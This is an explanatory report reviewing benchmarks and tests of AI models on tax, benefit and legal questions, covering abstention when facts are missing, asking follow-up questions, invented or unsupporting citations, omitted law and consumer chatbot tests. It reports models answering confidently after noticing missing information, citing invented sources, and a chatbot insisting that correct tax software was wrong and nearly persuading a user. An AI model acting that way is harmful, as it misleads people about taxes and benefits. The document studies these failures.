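The best-known evidence on training comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including over 35,000 questions with no definite answer. In one example, the model must work out how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without being told the dog's weight. The researchers also made ordinary math problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

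Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. Training for reasoning cut abstention by an average of 24 percent. Abstention fell even on math and science questions, where the training made the models' other answers more accurate. Letting one of the models reason for longer improved its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The written reasoning often included doubts, but the final answer was still definite.

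The researchers suspect that the reward used in training is responsible. Developers typically train reasoning on problems with known answers and reward the model for getting them right. If a right answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average. Abstaining always scores 0, so this training never favors leaving an answer blank.

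The earlier evidence comes from only two pairs of models from early 2025, but newer work found a similar pattern. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and chat versions from six model families. Although the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering. The chat models showed the opposite pattern overall. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people who did a similar task. All the models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result may not hold for the strongest current ones.

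Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often a model detects that a question lacks information and answers anyway. They tested two reasoning models on such questions, mostly in math, science and medicine, and used a model to check whether the written reasoning mentioned the missing information.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Qwen3-Thinking |
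|---|---|---|
| Noticed that information was missing | 45% | 53% |
| Abstained | 19% | 21% |
| Abstained when told to check the facts first | 53% | 66% |
| Abstained after special training | 89% | 72% |

So when these models noticed a gap, they still answered more than half of the time. Telling them to check first helped a great deal, but it lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models abstained more often when the prompt described when to abstain, though they doubt that this fixes the underlying problem.

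The special training requires the model to write down whether the question is answerable before it starts to solve it. In part of the reward, abstaining earns 1 point if information is missing and loses 1 point if it isn't, while a correct answer to a complete question earns 1. A model that solves 90 percent of complete questions therefore scores higher by abstaining only if the probability that something is missing is at least about two-thirds. The training made both models abstain slightly too often. They declined to answer 5 to 8 percent of complete questions, which they had almost never done before.

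Reasoning training does not fully explain the results of the tax experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons before it answers, yet when a case was missing a number, it left the answer blank 92 percent of the time, more often than any other model. One likely reason is that the instructions allowed blank answers. Tests such as the original SARA give credit only for a number, so a blank is always wrong.

Studies also differ in what they count as abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a caveat or an expression of doubt, while Sadowski and Chudziak counted only a blank, so the two studies' percentages can't be compared directly. A conditional answer is usually more useful than a blank to someone who wants to know what subsidy to expect. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes a way to train models to choose between asking, giving a conditional answer and abstaining. The researchers tested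 it only on single replies, so nobody answered the questions the models asked.

### When someone can answer the model's questions

A tax preparer or caseworker who notices that a fact is missing would normally ask for it. TaxLab withholds facts until the model asks for them, but it doesn't compare this with a version in which the model can't ask. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) makes that comparison for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food-assistance program. SNAP's rules are partly federal and partly set by each state, and in some states county offices run the program.

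The test has 459 scenarios, and Vals AI uses 230 of them for its published results. Each scenario has an opening question, such as whether a one-time bonus at work affects SNAP eligibility in Indiana, and background facts that the client has not yet mentioned. SNAP experts validated a list of points that a reliable answer should cover, about seven per question. GPT-5.5 plays the client, and Claude Opus 4.7 checks which points the answer covers. The score is the share of points covered, a form of item accuracy.

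Vals AI ran 12 models under four conditions. These are the average scores:

| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation with the client | 52.7% | 58.4% |

A conversation raised the average by 24.5 points, while web search raised it by only 4.5. Vals AI concludes that, as with human caseworkers, asking good follow-up questions matters more than looking up the rules.

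This is probably true to some extent, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the test, which Vals AI has since retired, gave a much smaller gain of about 7 points, from 42.9 to 50.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about the same in conversation in both versions (58.5 and 60.9 percent), but its score for single replies fell from 53.1 percent in the earlier version to 36.6 percent in the later one. The larger gain therefore comes mostly from lower scores for single replies, which the published results don't explain.

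The other reason is that the client can help the model. In a sample conversation published by Vals AI, a person in Missouri asks how long leftover benefits stay on their card after they lose eligibility. The model explains that a state can delete benefits after 274 days without card use or 274 days after each deposit. It says it cannot confirm which rule Missouri uses, and advises spending the money within nine months of each deposit.

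That is a sensible conditional answer, but the client asked the follow-up questions and the model asked none. The client's instructions included several points that a complete answer should cover, among them Missouri's actual rule. If this is typical, some of the 24.5 points come from the client asking about things that earn points on the experts' list, which real clients would rarely know to ask about.

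The model judge also made grading errors, agreeing with the experts on 80.6 percent of a sample of 124 points. It wrongly failed 15 points and wrongly passed 7, so the published scores may be several percentage points too low.

Vals AI tests newer models only with both conversation and web search. As of October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.9 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9 percent. Claude Opus 5 took about half an hour per question, much longer than most people would wait for a chatbot.

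The ranking differs considerably from PolicyEngine's, where models received the household's facts at the start. GPT-6 Sol got 95 percent of those answers exactly right but scored 56.6 percent on SNAP, 40th of 50 models. Claude Opus 5 came first on SNAP, though it got only 84 percent of PolicyEngine's answers exactly right. The tests differ in many other ways, but a model that calculates well from complete facts is evidently not always good at helping someone whose facts are incomplete.

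In the original study, models had their lowest average scores on questions about denied applications (41.2 percent) and fraud (41.5 percent), but those topics had only three and six questions. The results for income (54.8 percent on 43 questions) and household composition (55.1 percent on 22) are more reliable, and more worrying for anyone who wants a calculation, because SNAP benefits depend directly on both. The experts noticed that models did badly when the answer depended on a local office's procedures, a recent change in the law or several rules at once.

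Models also have to recognize when they have asked enough questions. In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) had older models question simulated New York households about their eligibility for 82 benefits and other public programs. After each reply, the researchers asked the model whether it had enough information. Models often said yes before they had collected the relevant facts. Llama 3.1 8B stopped after an average of six questions, while the larger Llama 3.1 70B asked about 82 questions and often reached the limit.

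Toles and colleagues got better results by having GPT-4o first turn the eligibility rules into a short program. The program starts with no facts about the household and halts whenever it needs one, and GPT-4o then asks the user for that fact. GPT-4o scored 55.6 with this method and at most 40.8 without it, on a 0-to-100 accuracy scale that penalizes both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The program can't fill in a missing fact on its own, but it can still leave out a condition if GPT-4o translated the rules badly.

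Contradictions remain difficult even when the user would clear them up if asked. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on helping simulated users find social services in Indiana. Some users contradicted themselves once, for example by saying that Thursday morning suited them and then that it didn't. If the model asked, they gave the true answer. GPT-5.4 found the right service for 81 percent of straightforward users and 19 percent of those who contradicted themselves. Qwen3.7-Max's success rate fell from 85 to 42 percent.

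Part of this drop may come from the limit of eight turns per conversation. Six of the seven models used more than seven turns on average with self-contradictory users, so many conversations probably ended before the model had made a recommendation. Only Qwen3.6-35B-A3B used fewer, about four, and it had the best result, 50 percent. But it entered all the person's requirements correctly in only 15 percent of these conversations, so many of its correct recommendations were based on incomplete or wrong facts.

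## Tests of whether models find the right law and cite real sources

Even with complete facts, a model has to find the rules that apply to them. Documents or web search brought only modest average gains in TaxLab and on SNAP questions, so much depends on what a model finds and how it uses it. The premium tax credit can illustrate four things that go wrong:

- *The source does not exist.* The model cites a revenue procedure that the IRS never issued.
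- *The source is real but does not support the claim.* The model cites section 36B for the 2026 rate of 9.96 percent, but the section itself gives 9.5 percent.
- *The source supports the claim but is unreliable or outdated.* The model cites a website that wrongly says there is no income limit in 2026.
- *The model never finds the governing source.* It calculates a credit for a married person who files separately and misses the rule that generally denies it.

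A reader can catch an invented source by looking it up, and an unsupported claim by reading the cited page. Recognizing an outdated page takes some knowledge of the field. If the model never found a relevant rule, the answer contains nothing a reader could check to discover the omission.

### Invented sources

In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had eight ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then looked up the more than 8,000 court cases the models cited. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the reference belonged to a case with another name. The share of false citations fell from about 25 percent for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 percent for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

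If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22 percent chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74 percent chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. These rates are for court cases and may not carry over to tax and benefit calculations, which depend mostly on statutes, regulations and agency guidance. The rates also depend on the database used for checking, since a real source looks invented if it is missing from the database. This dependence is the main point of *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026).

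Legal publishers have promised that retrieval prevents such errors. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that promise by putting over 200 questions to three research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools "hallucinated" in 17 to 33 percent of their answers, meaning that an answer made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* misreports these figures as rates of fabricated citations, but they also include other false statements and real sources cited for claims they do not support.

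In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 research questions without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT and three specialized legal products were 78 to 81 percent accurate. Magesh and colleagues had earlier found accuracy of 65 percent for LexisNexis's tool and 42 percent for Westlaw's. The difference does not measure progress, because the newer study included neither tool and used different questions, and companies could withdraw their products before publication.

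The specialized products scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. ChatGPT did better only on questions that required the latest information, probably because it searches the open web, while legal products often search only their own databases. This exception matters for tax and benefit rules because some of their parameters are set each year.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

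In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with links to sources. The reports covered general topics, not specifically law. A model judge then compared each claim with the page cited for it. The table gives some of the results in percent.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 | 96 | 77 |
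| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 92 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 94 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 83 | 45 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99 | 87 | 39 |

The last column may be too harsh. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software treated it as the source for every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant it to support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier test in which cited pages supported 78 percent of claims for the weakest system and 94 percent for the strongest.

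Onweller and colleagues examined two models under different limits on searches and other tool calls. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Models also do not reliably notice wrong citations when given the cited text. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, replaced citations in court opinions and legal briefs with wrong ones. Models caught 93 to 100 percent of the citations to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. They tended to accept a wrong page if it was on the right topic.

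The equivalent in tax law is citing the right section but the wrong subsection, though Verma did not test statutes. A few of the pages counted as wrong may have supported the claim, since legal analysts agreed with the expected labels only 84 to 88 percent of the time.

### Outdated law in official sources

Retrieval can correct an outdated figure. In an example from *L-MARS* (2025), a model had to state the 2025 standard deduction for a single person without searching. It added a guess for inflation to the 2024 figure and chose $15,350. With current IRS pages, the system found the correct amount, $15,750.

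But retrieval can also bring in outdated law, even from an official text. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested STARA, a research tool that searches state statutes. STARA reported that Michigan sets weekly unemployment benefits at 67 percent of a person's average after-tax wage. The statute contains this formula, but only for benefit years that began before October 1, 2000. Someone checking the citation would catch the error only by reading the dates.

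Tests rarely check whether models find the right law and cite real sources. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found no test that checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

### Tax Agent Bench

Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests tax research as a whole and scores models on 193 private questions written by tax professionals. About 60 percent are on federal corporate income tax, and the rest cover partnerships, state and local tax, pricing between related companies, and employment tax. Models can search the web, retrieve statutes and regulations by citation, read documents and use a calculator. They have three hours per question and submit a written answer with sources.

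Each question has a rubric, a list of points that the answer should contain. There are about 24 per question on average, each weighted from 1 to 3, and about 40 percent are "must-pass". GPT-5.4 acts as the judge. The rubric score is the weighted share of points that the answer earns, but it drops to zero if the answer misses any must-pass point. Citation quality is the share of cited sources that lead to a real, authoritative document. The final score is:

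task score = rubric score × (0.7 + 0.3 × citation quality)

An answer that passes every must-pass check and earns 17 of 20 weighted points has a rubric score of 0.85. If six of its eight sources are real, its citation quality is 0.75 and its task score is 0.85 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75) = 0.786. With all eight sources invented, the answer would still score 0.595. Missing a single must-pass check would reduce the score to zero, even if all eight sources were real.

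A maximum penalty of 30 percent is reasonable if the score measures only whether an answer is right, because the rubric already checks that and may require the answer to name the controlling section. The penalty seems too low if the score is meant to show whether someone can rely on the answer. A tax adviser has no rubric and has to check an answer largely by following its sources, and would discard it on finding that all eight were invented.

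The penalty for an invented source also shrinks as the list of sources grows. Claude Fable 5.1's published answer to a sample question lists 21 sources. One invented source in a list that long would lower a score by 1.4 percent, compared with 15 percent in a list of two.

A more serious limitation is that the citation-quality score does not measure whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. Citing section 36B for the 9.96 percent rate would earn full marks because the section is real and authoritative, even though it does not state that rate. The results from Onweller and colleagues suggest that citation quality and actual support could differ widely. The rubric catches some of these mistakes, but only when the unsupported claim affects a point it grades.

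Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score, 77.6 percent. The best scores by category were:

| Category | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and calculations | 88.0% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Rule and source lookup | 81.3% | GLM 5.3 |
| Recent changes and comparisons | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Applying rules to a set of facts | 79.3% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Forms and filings | 73.2% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
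| Disputes and precedence of rules | 71.1% | GLM 5.3 |

Nearly every model scored highest on calculation, so it is probably easier than finding the law, although the 7-point gap between the two best scores could be chance with 30 questions in each category. The differences between models are larger. On source lookup, GPT 5.5 scored 44.2 percent, 37 points below GLM 5.3. GPT 5.5 may have found the right source more often than its score suggests, because an answer that names the right rule still scores zero if it leaves out another must-pass point.

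Claude Fable 5.1 met every criterion on 49.2 percent of the questions, and no other model did better. GPT 5.5 did so on 21.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra on 20.7 percent. These two wrote some of the shortest answers, about 1,000 words each, while the three most accurate models averaged 2,400 to 2,800 words. The experts' reference answers averaged 601 words. The scoring favors long answers because they are more likely to include a required point and lose nothing for false statements outside the rubric.

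Scores can depend heavily on the rubric, as one of the public questions shows. In some states, a partnership can pay income tax on behalf of its partners, who then get a credit. The question is how New York and California differed in 2025 in allocating this credit and refunding any excess. New York refunds the excess, while California lets the partner carry it forward for up to five years. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero, eleven of them because they didn't explain how New York treats a partner with credits from more than one partnership.

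The question doesn't mention such a partner. An expert may well consider the point essential, but some of the zero-scoring answers may have been good enough for someone who only wanted to know about the refund. Vals AI also lists the governing New York statute as missing from Claude Fable 5.1's answer, even though the answer cites New York Tax Law section 606(kkk) near the top. Either the rubric required a different section or the judge made a mistake.

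### LexAgentHallu

Tax Agent Bench grades only the final answer. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also examines the steps that led to it. Its test has 3,414 cases in Chinese law, mostly criminal and civil, and sorts errors into 27 types across two layers.

The first layer covers errors in legal content, which involve authority, legal doctrine, court procedure or the application of rules to facts. One type is an invented source, such as "Article 1300" of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles. Another is a misapplied source, such as citing an article on a couple's joint property as the rule on their joint debts. A third is an omitted exception, such as discussing liability for breach of contract without mentioning the exemption for events beyond anyone's control. The second layer covers errors in how the system worked, such as settling on a conclusion too early, forgetting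 facts and misreading search results.

A model judge found errors of legal content in 88 to 94 percent of runs and errors in the working process in 46 to 93 percent. Depending on the model and the software around it, 89 to 99 percent of runs had at least one error of either kind. Among runs that answered an objective question correctly, an average of 68 percent still contained an error of legal content.

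These rates are too high to apply to ordinary legal questions. Zhou and colleagues filtered many of the objective questions, keeping only those that six other models had failed on all four attempts. Counting runs with at least one error also magnifies the judge's mistakes, and legal experts agreed with only 87 percent of its decisions. If the judge wrongly reported each of the 19 types of legal error 3 percent of the time, independently, 44 percent of flawless runs would appear to contain an error. On average, runs contained 26 to 36 percent of the types of legal error that could have occurred in them, a measure that is less sensitive to the judge's mistakes but still high.

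The test provides less information about omitted law than its classification suggests. Zhou and colleagues do not give separate rates for omitted exceptions or misapplied sources. They also instruct the judge to count an omitted exception only if it makes the final answer wrong, and not to count an incomplete list of sources. Omitted exceptions therefore shouldn't contribute to the 68 percent. A model that ignored an exception but happened to reach the right result would not be marked down for the omission, although the same omission could change the result for another client.

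### Why missing law is harder to detect

A reader can check a citation by reading the source, but finding an omission requires knowing which other rules apply, which can't be learned from the answer itself. DAPLab could detect omissions in TaxLab because it had already coded the rules and recorded which ones each return used, but most legal questions don't come with a list of the rules that apply.

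Afane and colleagues measured omissions in unemployment insurance, where there is a list of rules to check against: attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months each year compiling tables of state rules. The researchers turned the tables into 1,647 yes/no questions, such as whether a state can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment payments. In the table, *recall* is the share of the listed rules that a tool found, and *precision* is the share of its "yes" answers that matched the list.

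| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 29% | 69% |
| Westlaw AI | 91% | 50% |
| STARA | 87% | 76% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 100% | 50% |

Lexis+ AI missed 71 percent of the rules. Westlaw AI had high recall, but its precision was no better than if it had answered "yes" to every question. Its limit of 300 characters per question may have hurt its results, because the researchers had to cut most of the context.

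The researchers then examined STARA's 181 apparent false alarms and found that in 135 of them, STARA was right and the attorneys had missed the rule. For example, it found five more states that let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business or have a law authorizing such a program. Counting the 135 answers as correct raised STARA's accuracy from 83 to 92 percent. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA, and they did not recheck the other tools' answers as fully, so the corrected figure isn't a fair basis for comparing the three tools.

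The review could find the rules the attorneys had missed only because STARA had supplied a citation for each one. Rules that both missed are still unknown. STARA missed 69 rules that the attorneys found, the attorneys missed 135 that STARA found, and both found roughly 500. If their omissions were independent, both would have missed about 19 more rules (69 × 135 ÷ 500). The real number is probably higher, because unusual wording can cause both attorneys and software to miss the same rule.

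## Public chatbots in use: specialists' tests and reported cases

In a survey of more than 1,000 Americans shortly before enrollment for 2027 opened, 48 percent had used an AI tool to review health plans (Casolo, 2026, *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans*). The survey came from eHealth, an insurance broker, and its figure may be too high for the whole population. A nationally representative survey of over 5,500 adults in late 2025 by West Health (2026) and Gallup found that one in four had used AI for health information or advice of any kind. Use has probably grown since then, but it is unlikely that almost twice as many people now use AI just to compare plans.

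OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that ChatGPT receives 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including questions about prices, claims and eligibility. The number of people sending them is smaller, since one conversation can contain many messages, and presumably only some of those people want a calculation.

Tests of consumer chatbots are much smaller than the benchmarks described so far. Usually a specialist types in a few questions and checks the answers. But the specialists use the same apps as the public, and their questions are closer to what a customer would ask.

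### Health-insurance questions

In *Can AI help you shop for health insurance?*, a health policy analyst and former broker describes trying Google's AI and ChatGPT in 2026. When the analyst asked Google whether they were eligible for a subsidy, the AI correctly began by asking for the household's size and income. The analyst answered four people and $100,000, and the AI replied that a household of four qualifies with an income up to $132,000. The AI had used the newer poverty guideline, so it gave the limit for 2027.

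When the analyst asked for the subsidy amount, Google's AI used the outdated 9.5 percent contribution instead of 9.96 percent, which made its answer $460 too high.

Two other mistakes were more serious because the chatbots chose the wrong program. The analyst told Google's AI that they were single, lived in Colorado and earned $21,000. It answered that they were "highly likely" to get a marketplace subsidy, plus $80 a month from the state. In fact, a single adult with that income is eligible for Medicaid in Colorado, where the limit is $22,024, and therefore can't get either subsidy. The current year's poverty guideline, which was the wrong one for the family of four, would have been correct here because Medicaid uses it.

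In the other case, the analyst told ChatGPT that they lived in Minnesota and earned $30,000. ChatGPT said they could get subsidies through the state's marketplace. It missed MinnesotaCare, a public program for people who earn too much for Medicaid but no more than 200 percent of the federal poverty level. Anyone eligible for MinnesotaCare can't get the marketplace subsidies. The answer is wrong for any household size, because a larger household with the same income would be even further below the limit.

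A marketplace application would normally catch both mistakes, because the marketplace itself checks whether applicants qualify for other programs. The mistakes would do more harm to someone who decided not to apply because even a subsidized plan seemed too expensive.

The last example is about choosing a plan. A 50-year-old in Dallas earns $80,000 and needs both hips replaced, so they will reach the plan's limit on out-of-pocket costs whichever plan they buy. ChatGPT correctly said that they wouldn't get a subsidy, but it also advised that Bronze plans, which have low premiums and high out-of-pocket costs, are usually a poor choice before major surgery. The analyst looked up the cheapest plan of each kind:

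| Plan | Yearly premiums | Out-of-pocket limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | $6,901 | $10,600 | $17,501 |
| Bronze | $7,264 | $10,600 | $17,864 |
| Gold | $9,866 | $9,000 | $18,866 |
| Silver | $11,193 | $8,900 | $20,093 |

Someone who bought the Silver plan instead of Bronze would pay $2,229 more for the year. ChatGPT gave a common rule of thumb, but the question called for adding two numbers for each plan, which required local prices.

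The analyst chose these cases to illustrate the weaknesses of AI and did not report how many questions the chatbots got right. The examples are good evidence that such mistakes happen in ordinary use, but they can't show how often.

### A tax question worked in full

The Finance Buff, a personal-finance blog by Harry Sit, published a more demanding test in 2026. Jill is single and 63. In 2026 she receives:

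- $30,000 from Social Security
- $10,000 from interest and withdrawals from a retirement account
- $37,000 from qualified dividends and long-term capital gains, which have lower tax rates
- $1,000 of tax-exempt interest from municipal bonds

She also puts $4,400 into a health savings account (HSA) and gives $1,500 in cash to charity. Sit asked the chatbots to calculate accurately how much federal income tax she owes, using only 2026 amounts from official IRS sources.

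The calculation has four steps:

1. Work out how much of the Social Security is taxable. Jill's other taxable income, after the HSA deduction, is $42,600. Adding the tax-exempt interest and half of her benefits gives $58,600, which is $24,600 above a $34,000 threshold. The taxable part is 85 percent of that excess plus $4,500, or $25,410.
2. Add this to the $42,600. Her adjusted gross income is $68,010.
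3. Subtract the standard deduction of $16,100 and a charitable deduction of $1,000. Before 2026, people who took the standard deduction generally got nothing for their donations, but a new rule lets a single person deduct up to $1,000. Jill's taxable income is $50,910.
4. Apply the rates. Of the $50,910, $37,000 is dividends and gains, which leaves $13,910 of ordinary income. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025) sets the rate at 10 percent up to $12,400 and 12 percent above it, so the tax on this part is $1,240 + $181 = $1,421. Dividends and gains count as the top part of her income, and they are tax-free up to a total taxable income of $49,450. The remaining $1,460 is taxed at 15 percent, which adds $219.

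The total is $1,640, the same as the result from Sit's own tax calculator.

Sit used the free version of each chatbot with its reasoning mode on. After the first answers, he told all four he had heard that people taking the standard deduction could deduct cash donations, up to a limit, from 2026. He also told ChatGPT that another AI model had calculated a different taxable amount of Social Security.

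| Chatbot | First answer | After the hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking Mini | $325 | $1,640 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $1,910 | $1,640 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $1,910 | $1,411 |
| Grok 4.20 Expert | $1,910 | $1,411 |

Two wrong answers came up more than once. One results from leaving out the charitable deduction, and the other from subtracting it too early, before calculating adjusted gross income. The next table shows the calculation with each mistake.

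| | Correct | Deduction missed | Deduction too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income other than Social Security | $42,600 | $42,600 | $41,600 |
| Taxable Social Security | $25,410 | $25,410 | $24,560 |
| Adjusted gross income | $68,010 | $68,010 | $66,160 |
| Taxable income | $50,910 | $51,910 | $50,060 |
| Tax on ordinary income | $1,421 | $1,541 | $1,319 |
| Tax on dividends and gains | $219 | $369 | $92 |
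| Total tax | $1,640 | $1,910 | $1,411 |

Missing the $1,000 deduction costs Jill $270, which is surprisingly large for someone in the 12 percent bracket. The deduction would save her $120 on ordinary income and another $150 by moving $1,000 of her gains below the tax-free limit.

Subtracting the $1,000 deduction too early makes the tax $229 too low. The deduction then also reduces the income that determines how much Social Security is taxable, so another $850 that should be taxed at the same combined rate of 27 percent goes untaxed.

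ChatGPT's first answer was wrong about Social Security. A tax of $325 would fit taxable benefits of roughly $14,000 instead of $25,410.

Gemini and Grok probably put the deduction in the wrong place because many web pages do. The U.S. Code's *Taxable income defined* (2023) lists the charitable deduction among the amounts to subtract from adjusted gross income, and the later text in Counsel Stack's *26 U.S.C. § 63* keeps it there. But the Tax Foundation, a well-known research organization, calls it an "above-the-line" deduction, the usual term for one that lowers adjusted gross income. Regions Bank's *2026 charitable deduction rules* also states that it reduces adjusted gross income.

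Sit blames such pages for the error, and one of the blog's readers found some support for this by repeatedly asking Grok for the legal authority behind its answer. Grok cited the statute but kept giving weight to tax professionals who contradicted it, and finally recommended waiting for the IRS to publish its 2026 instructions. Sit had asked for official sources only, but this evidently didn't keep the other pages out.

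In this test, Claude and ChatGPT reached the right answer only after someone who already knew about the deduction mentioned it. A user who had never heard of it would have had no reason to doubt the $1,910 figure, especially after getting it from three chatbots.

All four chatbots took the right steps in the right order, which Sit considers more valuable to a learner than the final number. Sit also points out that most people wouldn't find a good calculator for the current year, so their realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a web search that leads to the same faulty pages.

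Asking each chatbot one question once can't establish an error rate, and the same prompt might have produced different answers if run again. Sit designed the question to be hard, with two tax brackets, partly taxable benefits and a brand-new rule. Three of the four chatbots first answered $1,910, which would have been correct if Jill had given nothing to charity.

Another of the blog's readers described the same kind of problem in real use. The reader's tax software correctly advised itemizing deductions, because Congress had raised the limit on the deduction for state and local taxes. ChatGPT insisted that the software was wrong, kept citing sources from before the change, and nearly persuaded the reader.

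### Larger tests of tax questions

In March 2026, The New York Times tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on eight invented tax situations from TaxSlayer's training materials. On average, the chatbots got the refund or the amount owed wrong by more than $2,000, and they still made mistakes when they had every form they needed. The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026) reprints the results.

An average over eight situations is a poor guide to the typical error, because one very wrong return can account for most of the average. The most advanced models did better when the reporters sorted the information by IRS document and uploaded the documents. Most people can't do this, because they don't know which documents matter. In one case, Claude identified a missing form, downloaded it and calculated the correct refund.

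Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes a test by the personal-finance company NerdWallet. Three people each asked ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity the same seven questions, producing 63 transcripts. Three questions came from an IRS practice quiz for tax professionals and had a single right answer. The other four were open-ended, such as what a first-time filer needs to do. For these, the testers had a made-up life story and revealed its details only if a chatbot asked.

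The chatbots got nearly all the quiz questions right. On the open-ended questions they made several errors that would change a calculation:

- They gave a standard deduction that was off by nearly $3,000. For someone in the 12 percent bracket, that changes the tax by about $360.
- They said that a tax credit for electric vehicles was still available for a new Tesla, when it had ended.
- They said that none of the filer's $10,000 in overtime pay was deductible.
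- They told people to file in the wrong state.

Specialists' answers can be incomplete too, particularly on new rules. In its correction on overtime, NerdWallet says the $10,000 is deductible, but the new deduction covers only the part of overtime pay above the normal hourly rate. If the $10,000 was the full pay for hours at time and a half, only about $3,333 of it counts.

The chatbots also made many unsupported assumptions. Each conversation began with an instruction to forget earlier chats and assume nothing about the user. Even so, chatbots used details from earlier questions, and one apparently inferred where the tester lived from the location of their internet connection. One of the made-up filers was a student living in Massachusetts whose family and summer job were in New York, and a chatbot confused the two states. Several times, chatbots assumed the user was filing as single and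 didn't mention any other filing status.

The answers also varied between conversations. When the testers asked for an estimate of a tax bill, one answer was about $32,267 and another was "tens of thousands". The vaguer answer is less useful, but it may have been more honest if the user hadn't yet supplied enough facts for an estimate to the dollar.

Woock reports themes and examples but no overall score, so readers can't compare the chatbots or calculate an error rate. NerdWallet used the default version of each chatbot, as most people do, and a stronger version might have done better.

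### How accurate human counselors are

Judging chatbots fairly requires comparing them with the help people would otherwise get. In the US, the State Health Insurance Assistance Program (SHIP) offers free advice on Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. In *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs* (Dugan, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), mystery shoppers aged 55 and over contacted SHIP offices in 16 states between September 2023 and August 2024. The shoppers followed a script, and the researchers graded the counselors' answers.

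The table shows some of the results in percent. (A few shoppers didn't ask every part of a question, so some rows add up to less than 100.)

| Question | Accurate and complete | Accurate but incomplete | No real answer | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When can I enroll and change plans? | 57 | 33 | 7 | 3 |
| Can I keep my employer's coverage instead? | 63 | 23 | 3 | 11 |
| What is the premium for this plan? | 19 | 48 | 22 | 9 |
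| What is this plan's out-of-pocket limit? | 47 | 11 | 28 | 14 |
| Is this doctor in the plan's network? | 26 | 0 | 65 | 9 |
| Who pays for long-term care if I also have Medicaid? | 10 | 59 | 9 | 21 |
| Average of all questions | 40.0 | 34.3 | 18.1 | 6.7 |

The counselors rarely gave wrong information, but they often left something out. Two thirds gave an accurate premium for the plan, but fewer than a third of those added that the customer would also have to pay the separate premium for Medicare Part B, the same kind of missed provision found in chatbots' answers.

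When counselors didn't know whether a doctor was in the network, they mostly abstained by telling the shopper to ask the plan. A shopper who hears this at least knows that the question is still open.

Counselors were hard to reach. The shoppers couldn't complete 39.9 percent of 306 attempts, often because nobody called back. They completed all 45 in-person visits, where counselors gave accurate and complete answers 51.8 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent by phone. A chatbot, by contrast, answers immediately at any hour. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours.

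These results don't show whether counselors or chatbots are more accurate, because the shoppers asked about Medicare options and the chatbot tests covered taxes and marketplace subsidies. The researchers also counted an answer as incomplete if it left out any required part, a standard that the small chatbot tests mostly didn't use. The study does show that asking a human expert doesn't guarantee a complete answer.

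### Disputes over medical bills

Some people use chatbots to challenge medical bills. The New York Times followed several of them in an article that the Miami Herald republished as *Patients are using chatbots to fight medical bills, with mixed results*.

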